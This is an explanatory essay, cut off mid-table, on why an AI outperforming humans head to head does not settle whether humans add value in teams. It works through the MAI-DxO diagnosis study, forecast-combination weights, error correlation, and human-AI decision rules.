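# Why outperforming humans head to head says little about whether humans add value

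## The inference and what it leaves out

Researchers often measure an AI system by giving it and a group of people the same task and comparing their scores. In these head-to-head comparisons, the AI and the people work separately and never produce a joint answer. AI systems now win many of them, but a win doesn't show that people have nothing left to add, as commentators often assume. The scores show who is right more often, but not whether the AI and the people go wrong on the same cases or whether one could correct the other. The value of keeping a person involved depends on both.

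### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published a test of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that steers a language model through a medical case step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who didn't. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

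The complex set consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) called these cases "highly unusual and confusing". The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes how a case runs. The physician or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that antimicrobial drugs have not relieved. The participant can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. If the participant orders a test that the published case never mentions, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because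 in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had hinted that the participant was on the wrong track.

Another model then grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. *SDBench*, the page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues that documents the benchmark as it stood when published in *Science*, keeps the invented results and the grading rule.

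The physicians' working conditions have drawn criticism since the preprint, in which the physicians scored 20% and the system scored up to 85.5%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had restricted its 21 generalists' access to textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, all of which doctors rely on in ordinary practice. The 2026 results partly address this objection. Physicians scored 14 points higher with references than without, but still 47 points below the system. However, each physician still worked alone, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would often take over such unusual cases.

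Even with those reservations, 83 against 36 is a big difference, and it is good evidence that MAI-DxO solves written cases of this kind better than a lone generalist does. But the study never paired physicians with the system, so it doesn't show what a generalist would have added. MAI-DxO got about one complex case in six wrong. A physician reviewing one of those diagnoses might have spotted the mistake, asked for the test that exposed it, or agreed with the wrong answer. On the other cases, a physician might have led the system to change a correct diagnosis.

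The simulation also rules out one way a physician might help. In a clinic, a doctor may have private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome but that the AI never received, such as how the patient walked into the room or what a relative mentioned in the corridor. In the simulation, all information comes from the gatekeeper as text, and the system could learn anything by asking that a physician could. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes it a poor guide to settings where the doctor knows something the system doesn't.

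MAI-DxO's design illustrates why a contributor's solo score is a poor measure of its worth. The system has a single language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one tracks costs and one checks the work for consistency. The fifth, "Dr. Challenger", argues against the leading diagnosis. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues report that the system raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by 11 percentage points on average, but they do not say how much of that came from the challenger. The natural way to find out is to run the panel with and without Dr. Challenger, rather than have it diagnose 304 patients alone and compare its score with the panel's.

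Other prominent studies have the same gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the experiments involved actual emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports scores of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. Microsoft now plans its own study at Beth Israel, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Including real patients will make the study far more realistic, but it will still compare the system and physicians head to head.

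### The inference in three steps

The argument from results like these to the removal of people runs as follows:

1. The AI alone beats the human alone.
2. So the human's potential added value is zero.
3. So the human should be removed.

The argument covers only the AI alone and the human alone. It leaves out the team, meaning any arrangement in which both the person and the AI affect the final answer. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis and then decides is in a team with it. So is a doctor who never sees the AI's diagnosis, if a formula averages the doctor's estimate with the AI's.

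The human's potential added value is how much the best possible use of the human's judgment would improve on the AI alone. If we leave aside drawbacks such as salaries and delay, this value cannot be less than zero, because one option is to ignore the human's judgment.

Few people write the argument out like this. It tends to appear as a headline about AI beating doctors, followed by a question about whether doctors are still necessary. Carvalho and colleagues were responding to media claims like this, which drew on Microsoft's 2025 figures.

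Even if step 2 is true, it isn't enough to establish step 3. A hospital may want a doctor involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone answerable for the decision. Whether to remove human oversight is an open question in medicine, which a 2026 essay in the journal *JAMA* discusses. Step 2 also doesn't follow from step 1, even if only accuracy matters. Step 2 compares the AI alone with the best available team, but the head-to-head comparison in step 1 tests the AI only against the human alone.

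### Ten cases, filled in two ways

Suppose an AI and a doctor each diagnose the same ten patients. The AI gets eight right and the doctor gets six. Here are two ways the doctor's six correct diagnoses could be distributed among the patients.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 |
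| Doctor alone, version A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Doctor alone, version B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |

In version A, the doctor is right on cases 9 and 10, the two that the AI misses. Someone who could always pick the better of their two answers would score ten. In version B, the doctor also misses cases 9 and 10, so that person would score eight, the same as the AI alone. In both versions, the AI wins the head-to-head comparison eight to six.

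The same reasoning shows how little the published percentages pin down. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *h* for the human's, and *r* for the share of cases that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong. That share cannot be larger than *h*, since the human has to be right, or larger than 1 − *a*, since the AI has to be wrong. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, the share can also be as small as zero, because all the human's correct answers may fall on cases that the AI gets right too. So

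0 ≤ *r* ≤ min(*h*, 1 − *a*).

For Microsoft's complex cases, where *a* is 83% and *h* is 36%, *r* lies between 0 and 17 percentage points. The range is 0 to 20 points for the emergency cases and 0 to 33 for the OpenAI model at Beth Israel. Each upper limit is the AI's entire error rate. The physicians' accuracy on the complex cases would have to drop below 17% to narrow the range, and even the physicians without references did better than that. The physicians' low score, which makes the headlines, therefore places no limit on how many of the system's errors they could have corrected.

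Knowing the error correlation, the degree to which the human and the AI go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction, would narrow the range. If errors on the complex cases were independent, physicians would be right on about 36% of the system's misses, which comes to roughly 6 points. This is a guess, but the cases the system misses are probably hard for most generalists too, so the true figure may well be lower. Researchers who have a physician's answer and the system's answer to each case can count how many of the system's misses the physician got right, but nobody can recover that count from the two averages.

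### Why the room is only a ceiling

Version A has room for two more correct diagnoses, but achieving them requires knowing when to listen to the doctor.

The AI and the doctor disagree on six of the ten cases in version A. The AI is right on four of them (cases 5 to 8) and the doctor on two (cases 9 and 10). An override, a human decision that replaces the AI's answer, may correct an error or introduce one. A doctor who overrides at every disagreement corrects two errors but introduces four, which lowers the total to six. To reach ten, the doctor must override on cases 9 and 10 and accept the AI's answers on cases 5 to 8, without knowing the correct answers in advance.

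Whether that is feasible depends on what other information is available at the time. If the doctor feels sure about cases 9 and 10 and unsure about the other four, a simple combination rule (the procedure that turns the two judgments into one answer) is enough. It uses the doctor's answer when the doctor is sure and the AI's answer otherwise. If nothing distinguishes the two cases from the four, the best rule is to use the AI's answer every time, which gives a score of eight. The doctor's potential added value is then zero, despite the room.

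So an AI can win head to head whether the human adds a lot or nothing. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the table either that people must be useful or that they can't be.

This ceiling applies only if the final answer has to be the one that either the AI or the doctor started with. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that an exchange between the two may end in an answer that neither proposed at the start. A doctor's objection might lead the AI to order one more test, and the result might point to a third disease. So a team could in principle get case 9 right even in version B.

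### What a working team delivers

Potential added value is how much the best possible use of a person's judgment could improve on the AI alone. Realised added value is how much a particular working arrangement does improve on it, measured as the team's score minus the AI's. Realised added value can be negative. For the doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement in version A, it is minus two cases.

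Two further terms describe how a team compares with its members. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. Synergy means that the team does better than both. Many papers call synergy complementarity, and Ferrario and colleagues define it through error. If *L* is the average error on a set of cases, a team achieves complementarity when

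*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}.

The difference between augmentation and synergy is easy to miss and can be large. If physicians with references had worked through Microsoft's complex cases together with MAI-DxO and reached 60%, that would be augmentation. AI would have raised the doctors' accuracy by 24 points, but the team would still have scored 23 points below the system working alone. At 85%, the team would have achieved synergy, with a realised added value of 2 points. Whenever the AI is the stronger of the two, synergy is equivalent to a positive realised added value.

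Synergy also has weaknesses as a measure, several of which Ferrario and colleagues describe. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to override the AI today. It is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a team that gains half a point by doubling the doctor's working time from one that halves the error rate with no extra time or expense. Two very poor performers can achieve it by being less bad together than either is alone.

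A much better argument for removing people starts from experiments that include a team, in which the team has often done worse than the AI alone. This evidence bears directly on realised added value, and a hospital whose doctors lower the accuracy of the system they supervise has reason to change something. It could remove the doctors, or it could change when and how they can override the system. Poor results from one arrangement don't show that every other arrangement would fail. In version A, overriding at every disagreement loses two correct diagnoses, while a doctor who knew when not to override could have added two.

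## Averaging two estimates when one is less accurate

When the answer is a number, a team can settle on a value between the two estimates, which wasn't possible with the ten diagnoses. The course notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the example of a company with two forecasts of its sales, one from a statistical model and one from its regional sales managers. Even if the model has been clearly more accurate for years, mixing a little of the managers' forecast into the model's may give smaller errors than using the model alone. Whether it does depends on how the two sets of errors are related.

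### The best weight

Let *sA* and *sH* be the standard deviations of the AI's and the human's errors, which measure how large the errors typically are. Assume for now that neither estimate runs high or low on average. Let *r* now be the correlation between the two errors rather than a share of cases. It is 1 if the errors always move together, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they always move in opposite directions.

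If the human's estimate gets weight *w* and the AI's gets 1 − *w*, the team's average squared error is

*w*² *sH*² + (1 − *w*)² *sA*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r* *sA* *sH*.

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom:

*w* = (*sA*² − *r* *sA* *sH*) / (*sA*² + *sH*² − 2*r* *sA* *sH*).

The result goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). Putting the best weight back into the first expression gives the team's smallest possible error. Compared with the AI alone, squared error falls by the fraction

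(*sA* − *r* *sH*)² / (*sA*² + *sH*² − 2*r* *sA* *sH*).

This is the human's potential added value if every case gets the same weight. The numerator is a square, so the gain is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* equals *sA*/*sH*.

As with the diagnoses, a head-to-head comparison measures how accurate each contributor is (*sA* and *sH*) but not how their errors are related (*r*). The table shows how much *r* matters when the human's errors are typically twice the size of the AI's (*sA* = 1, *sH* = 2).

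| Error correlation *r* | Best weight for the human | Squared error at the best weight, against the AI alone | Squared error of a 50:50 average, against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 37.5% lower | the same |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% lower | 25% higher |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 6% lower | 50% higher |
| 0.5 | 0 | the same | 75% higher |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 12.5% lower | 100% higher |

The head-to-head result is identical in all five rows: the human's squared error is four times the AI's.

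The last column shows how a bad combination rule can hide the value that people add. With independent errors, any human weight between 0 and 0.4 beats the AI alone, but a plain average uses 0.5. A study that tested only the plain average would find that adding people raised squared error by 25%, although a weight of 0.2 would have cut it by 20%.

Bates and Granger's own example used two statistical methods to forecast monthly airline passenger miles in 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the figures. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and a plain average of them had 150, a fifth less than the better method. In July, one method missed by 24 in one direction and the other by 10 in the opposite direction, so the average missed by only 7. In March, both missed in the same direction, by 18 and 24, so averaging cancelled none of the error.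 Over the twelve months, *r* comes to about 0.56. With the same two scores, the average would have had a squared error of about 96 if the errors had been independent, and about 192, slightly worse than the better method, if *r* had been 1.

### Why the gain disappears at one value

The combined estimate is the AI's estimate plus *w* times the disagreement (the human's estimate minus the AI's). So the human is useful if the disagreement helps predict the AI's error. If the sales managers tend to forecast higher than the model in months when the model is too low, the company should move its forecast toward theirs. The best weight is the slope from a regression of the AI's shortfall (the true value minus the AI's estimate) on the disagreement, which is why researchers can use regressions to test for added value.

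When *r* equals *sA*/*sH*, the disagreement is uncorrelated with the AI's error. This happens, for example, if the human reproduces the AI's estimate and adds random noise to it. If the AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, the human's errors have a variance of 4, and *r* is 0.5. Someone who relied on the same information as the AI and reasoned the same way, but less consistently, would come close to this.

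The most accurate partner therefore isn't always the most useful. Suppose the company can pair its model either with the managers, whose errors are twice as large as the model's but independent of them, or with a second model, whose errors are only 1.2 times as large but have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's. Averaging in the managers' estimates cuts squared error by 20%, while averaging in the second model's cuts it by 0.3%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, makes the same point about choosing members for a group of forecasters.

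*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares human and language-model forecasts of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments. Here the AI was less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0285 compared with 0.0104 for the humans. The correlation between their errors was 0.216, well below the ratio of the spreads, about 0.6. The formula therefore gives the model a weight of roughly 0.2 and predicts a squared error 14% lower than that of the human forecasts alone.

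The benefit was smaller in practice because the human forecasts needed correcting first. Rescaling them without the model halved their squared error to 0.00524, and adding the model by a deliberately cautious rule lowered it only to 0.00510. The formula assumes each estimate has already been corrected for systematic error. A team that skips this correction can credit a partner with an improvement the team could have made alone.

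Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors less like the humans' by changing the prompt. Asking for contrarian reasoning raised the model's squared error to 0.0351, but it also moved the correlation to −0.338, and the combined error fell to 0.00490. Another prompt made the model much more accurate, with a squared error of 0.0185, but left the correlation almost unchanged, and the combined error was 0.00519. The combined error was therefore lowest with the least accurate version of the model, although the differences are small and this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task in which a positive correlation turned negative.

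The same paper reports a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. At that level, averaging the human and model forecasts would gain almost nothing. However, the paper also reports squared errors of about 0.5 there, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.25, so the correlation should be treated with some caution.

### Negative weights

When *r* is above *sA*/*sH*, the best weight for the human is negative, which means moving the AI's estimate away from the human's. For example, an AI and a human valuer might both overprice houses with a sea view, the human by more. If the human's figure is higher than the AI's, the true price is probably below both. With *r* at 0.75 in the table, the human's weight is −0.25, so an AI estimate of 104 and a human estimate of 108 combine to give 103.

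The human still adds information here, but a team would need to know the correlation well to use it. Lista (2016) discusses the same formula in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, which covers particle physics, where researchers combine measurements from different experiments. Once the correlation passes the point where the human's weight is zero, the calculated error falls as the correlation rises, and it becomes very sensitive to the correlation's value. If a team used the weight of −0.25 but *r* was really 0.5, its squared error would be 19% higher than the AI's.

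One remedy is to rule out negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and covariances, which guards against relying too heavily on those estimates. The human then gets a weight of zero, and adds nothing, whenever the correlation is *sA*/*sH* or higher.

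### The ambiguity decomposition

The formulas so far describe averages over many cases. A different piece of algebra holds exactly in every single case. In 1995, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that if the weights are positive and sum to one, then

team's squared error = weighted average of the members' squared errors − ambiguity.

They call disagreement within the team "ambiguity" and define it as the weighted average of the squared distances between each member's estimate and the team's. They derived the result for groups of neural networks, but it applies to any estimates.

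Suppose the truth is 100, the AI says 104 and the human says 90, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The team's estimate is 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 90 = 101.2, and its squared error is 1.2² = 1.44. The decomposition gives the same answer:

- The members' squared errors are 16 and 100, and their weighted average is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 100 = 32.8.
- The squared distances from 101.2 are 7.84 and 125.44, and their weighted average is 0.8 × 7.84 + 0.2 × 125.44 = 31.36.
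- The difference is 32.8 − 31.36 = 1.44.

If the human says 110 instead of 90, the human's error is still 10, so the individual scores don't change. The team's estimate is now 105.2, the ambiguity is only 5.76, and the squared error is 27.04. That is lower than the weighted average of 32.8 but much higher than the AI's 16.

Since ambiguity can't be negative, the team's squared error is never higher than the weighted average of its members' squared errors, but it may still be higher than its best member's. Giving the human a weight of 0.2 raises that average from the AI's 16 to 32.8, so the team beats the AI only if the ambiguity is larger than 16.8. The ambiguity is large enough when the human says 90, but not when the human says 110.

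Ambiguity is also useful because you can calculate it without knowing the truth. A company can measure today how far its managers and its model disagree about next year's sales. The disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, but the decomposition implies that their weighted average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples were worth labeling with the right answer, picking those on which their networks disagreed most.

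The original result covers only squared error and weighted averages. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to many other ways of scoring predictions, provided that the combination rule matches the score. For squared error, the matching rule is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, a common score for probability forecasts, it is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They also averaged over the different training data that each model might have received, and found that

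expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where noise is error that no predictor could avoid, bias is a model's systematic error, variance is its sensitivity to the particular training data, and diversity is the expected ambiguity.

More diversity reduces error only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues give an example with groups of neural networks that read handwritten digits. Groups of small networks were more diverse than groups of larger ones but made more errors, because the larger networks were individually much more accurate. So disagreement alone is not a reason to add a human partner. Error also can't be split into bias, variance and diversity in this way when answers are scored simply as right or wrong, because the effect of disagreement then depends on which member is right.

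### What a large gap in accuracy does show

For numerical estimates, a head-to-head comparison is informative if the gap is very large. With independent errors, the best possible gain from a fixed weight is

*sA*² / (*sA*² + *sH*²).

If the errors aren't negatively correlated and neither estimate gets a negative weight, the gain is at most 50% when the two are equally accurate, 20% when the human's errors are twice the size of the AI's, 10% when they are three times the size, and about 1% when they are ten times the size. As the gap grows, a smaller correlation is enough to eliminate the gain. When the human's errors are ten times the size of the AI's, a correlation of 0.1 does so.

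Negative correlations would raise the limit. With a tenfold gap and *r* at −0.3, the gain would be 15%. But *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because they usually draw on overlapping information and similar methods. The same is probably true of many people and AI systems. So when an AI's errors are a tenth the size of a person's, it is roughly right to infer from the AI's win that the person adds almost nothing to a fixed average, and few companies would pay a team of managers to cut squared error by 1%.

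The main exception is when the managers have private information. A fixed weight treats every case alike, but managers whose forecasts are usually poor might know that a major customer is about to close. Suppose they know the exact answer in one month out of 20, and the company can recognise those months in advance. Using their figure in those months and the model's in the rest would cut total squared error by 5% compared with using the model alone, or by more if the model does worst in those months. This could happen even if the managers' overall score were ten times worse than the model's.

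### Estimating the weight from past cases

In practice, nobody hands the team *sA*, *sH* and *r*. It has to estimate the weight from past cases, and errors in the weight add to errors in the answer. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the extra squared error is

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the disagreement).

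The gain from the best weight equals the square of that weight times the same variance of the disagreement. So using an estimated weight helps only if its standard error is smaller than the best weight itself. When the best weight is 0.2, even a fairly imprecise estimate meets this condition, but when it is 0.01, as with independent errors and a tenfold gap, the standard error must be below 0.01.

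If the errors follow a normal distribution and the team estimates the weight by regression, it needs more than 6 past cases to beat the AI alone on average when *sH* is twice *sA* and the errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.25 instead, it needs more than 17. If *sH* is ten times *sA* and the errors are independent, it needs more than 102. Keeping nine-tenths of the gain takes roughly ten times as many cases. The past cases also need to come from the same AI, because if the company replaces its model, the old errors may be of little use for predicting the new model's errors.

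Forecasters have struggled for decades with the forecast combination puzzle, in which plain averages repeatedly beat weighted averages that should in theory be better. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes this to the error in estimating weights from limited data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds, drawing on earlier work, that the largest possible gain from optimal weights over a plain average is often smaller than the estimation error.

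A plain average of two forecasts works well when they are about equally accurate, as Bates and Granger's two methods were. The best weight for the weaker method was about 0.47, so estimating it instead of using 0.5 gained almost nothing. But if the human's errors are twice the size of the AI's, a plain average gives the human far too much weight.

Smith and Wallis's evidence also supports ignoring the correlation when estimating weights, which means treating *r* as zero. For the pair in the table, the human would then get a weight of 0.2. The team's squared error would be 4% lower than the AI's alone if *r* is actually 0.25, but 12% higher if it is 0.5. A smaller fixed weight is safer. With a weight of 0.1, squared error is 15% lower than the AI's if *r* is zero, 6% lower if it is 0.25, and 3% higher if it is 0.5.

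Byun and Wilder model a human who must decide whether to use an AI before seeing many outcomes, and so without knowing exactly how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the human did know, any new information from the AI would help. Without that knowledge, the human can still guarantee an improvement if the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated and the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a noisier human. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, their cautious rule beat the human alone only when the human was noisier than the AI.

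The same algebra applies with the roles reversed. Suppose a company has an accurate AI and less accurate managers, and their errors are positively correlated. There may be no positive weight on the managers' estimates that the company can be certain will improve on the AI alone, even if the managers know something the AI doesn't. The company would have to collect outcomes to find out whether a given weight helps.

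## Choosing between two answers when one source is usually right

Some questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, have only two answers. If the AI and the human disagree, the team can't settle on something in between and has to pick one answer. A head-to-head win is therefore much more informative here than it was for sales forecasts, and in one simple case it does show that the human adds no value.

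### Where the inference holds

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of cases and a human on 75%, and their errors are independent. Yes and no are equally common, each source is equally accurate on both, and a wrong yes costs as much as a wrong no. Out of 1,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

The human and the AI disagree on 300 cases, of which the AI gets 225 right and the human 75. If the team knows nothing else about these cases, its best rule is to follow the AI every time. The two agree on the other 700 cases and are right on 675 of them, so the team has no reason to change a shared answer either. The team therefore scores 90%, the same as the AI alone, and the human's potential added value is zero.

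The more accurate source is right in most of the disagreements, even if it leads by a single point and however correlated the errors are. This is because the number of cases only the AI gets right, minus the number only the human gets right, always equals the difference between their total scores (225 − 75 = 900 − 750).

As with the ten diagnoses, the human can help only if something separates the disagreements that the human wins from the rest.

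### When the AI is unsure

One candidate is the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI is still right on 90% of cases overall, but on 97.5% of the 80% of cases where it is sure and on only 60% of the rest. If the human takes over the unsure cases and is right on 75% of them, the team's accuracy is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 75% = 93%.

Errors fall from 10% to 7%, although the head-to-head score is still 90 to 75. The human is more accurate on the unsure cases, so the best rule for those cases is to follow the human.

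The example depends heavily on the human staying 75% accurate on cases the AI finds hard, and people may find many of the same cases hard. If the human's accuracy on them is 65%, the team gets 91%. At 60% there is no gain, and at 50% handing the cases over lowers the team's accuracy to 88%. A head-to-head comparison shows the human's accuracy on these cases only if it breaks the results down by the AI's confidence. That confidence also has to track the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time whether or not it was sure, handing cases to a human who is right 75% of the time would lower the team's accuracy.

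*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) found that endoscopists and a commercial AI were each right more often when their confidence was rated higher. In the study, 21 endoscopists classified 504 video clips of growths in the bowel, first alone and later with the AI. They also rated how confident the AI seemed, apparently judging by how steady its label was during the clip. The AI was right on 91% of the clips where they rated its confidence very high and on 72% where they rated it low. Working alone, the endoscopists were right on 85% of clips when they were very confident and on 64% when they had very little confidence. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

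### Unequal costs and rare conditions

The direction of a disagreement can also matter. For example, the same AI and human might screen 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are sick. The AI correctly classifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and the human 75% of each.

| Rule | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flag if either says yes | 25 | 2,925 | 2,950 |
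| Flag only if both say yes | 325 | 225 | 550 |

Flagging a patient when either the AI or the human raises an alarm cuts the share of sick patients missed from 10% to 2.5%, but it raises the share of healthy patients flagged from 10% to 32.5%. This adds 27 false alarms for each extra sick patient found, so the rule is better than the AI alone only if a miss is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If sick and healthy patients were equally common, a miss would need to be only more than three times as bad.

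If both kinds of error are equally bad, the team should instead flag only the patients whom both the human and the AI consider sick. This nearly halves the errors. Because the condition is rare, half of the AI's alarms are false, and when the human disagrees with an alarm, the human is right three times out of four. So a less accurate human can add a lot when one answer is more common than the other, even if both kinds of error are equally bad and the human and AI err independently.

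Some of this gain may be available without the human. If an AI produces a probability, changing its threshold for raising an alarm also trades misses against false alarms. The fair test is whether the team misses fewer sick patients than the AI alone with a threshold that produces the same number of false alarms.

### Different types of case

A team may also know what type of case it is dealing with. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models a team whose members have different average errors on different types. In its example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and there are two equally common types of case. The doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average and the AI by 0.5. These head-to-head scores are the same for all three teams below.

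| Team | Human's error on types 1 and 2 | AI's error on types 1 and 2 | Weight on the human for types 1 and 2 | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Teams A and B have identical members. Team A does worse than either member alone because it relies on the human where the AI is better, and vice versa. Team B does the opposite but still does slightly worse than the AI alone. Team C uses the same weights as Team B but beats both its members because their strengths differ more.

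Rearranging Donahue and colleagues' condition for synergy gives the team's gain over the AI alone:

gain = covariance of *w* with (AI's error − human's error) − (average *w*) × (human's average error − AI's average error),

where *w* is the weight on the human. The second term is the cost of giving weight to a less accurate partner, which is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for all three teams. The covariance measures how well the team puts that weight where the human is better. It is −0.16 for team A, 0.10 for B and 0.175 for C, so only C comes out ahead.

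So if the AI is at least as accurate as the human on every type, no team of this kind can beat it. Winning on every type is therefore much better evidence for the inference than winning on average. But the result assumes that the team's error on each type lies between its members' errors, which rules out the cancelling of opposite errors that makes averaging work. It also means that the team can't use differences between cases of the same type to choose between answers. If a study shows the AI ahead in every age group, a finer breakdown might still reveal patients on whom doctors do better.

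The human and the AI can achieve synergy even when they find the same cases hard. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, the human's errors are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but with the weights of teams B and C, the average error is again 0.45.

In this model, whenever a team achieves synergy, it does no better than the human alone on at least one type of case. In team C, the error on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of patients, one group gets worse diagnoses than it would without the AI, even though diagnoses improve on average.

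### Adding more people

In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and each human is right 75% of the time, with yes and no equally common. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the AI and 3 to 1 for each human. If everyone's errors are independent and two humans agree against the AI, their combined odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, the same as the AI's, so the two answers are equally likely to be right.

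Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, study an arrangement in which a second human settles disagreements between the first human and the AI. Writing *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for each human's, they estimate the team's accuracy as

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*ah* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first human and the AI are both right, where the second human correctly sides with the AI, and where the second human correctly sides with the first. With an AI at 90% and humans at 75%, the total is exactly 90%, so two humans add no more than one. With an AI at 80% and humans at 76%, it is 87%. Cabitza and colleagues report the same figure for this arrangement on knee MRI scans, using a simulated AI set to 80%.

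A third human changes the result for the stronger AI. If all three humans disagree with it, the odds are 3 to 1 that they are right. A team that overrides the AI only in those cases is right 92.8% of the time. A majority vote of the three humans would be right 84% of the time, so the group would score about six points below the AI head to head, even though using it to override the AI raises accuracy by almost three points. Real colleagues share training and habits, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller, and three humans who always gave the same answer would add no more than one of them would.

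### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these gains required knowing something about how the human and the AI behave together, such as the human's accuracy on the cases where the AI is unsure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that good individual confidence estimates are not enough.

In their setting, two or more members each give a probability that the answer is yes. The probabilities are calibrated, which means that of all the cases where a member says 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no, with no randomness, and the score is the share of right answers. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the team's *least* accurate member in every possible situation. They prove that any reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when another member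 is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (It may also treat a probability of exactly 50% as always yes or always no.)

Here is an example with 64 cases, built by the method in their proof.

| Number of cases | Right answer | AI's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 90% | 40% |
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 90% |
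| 27 | Yes | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |

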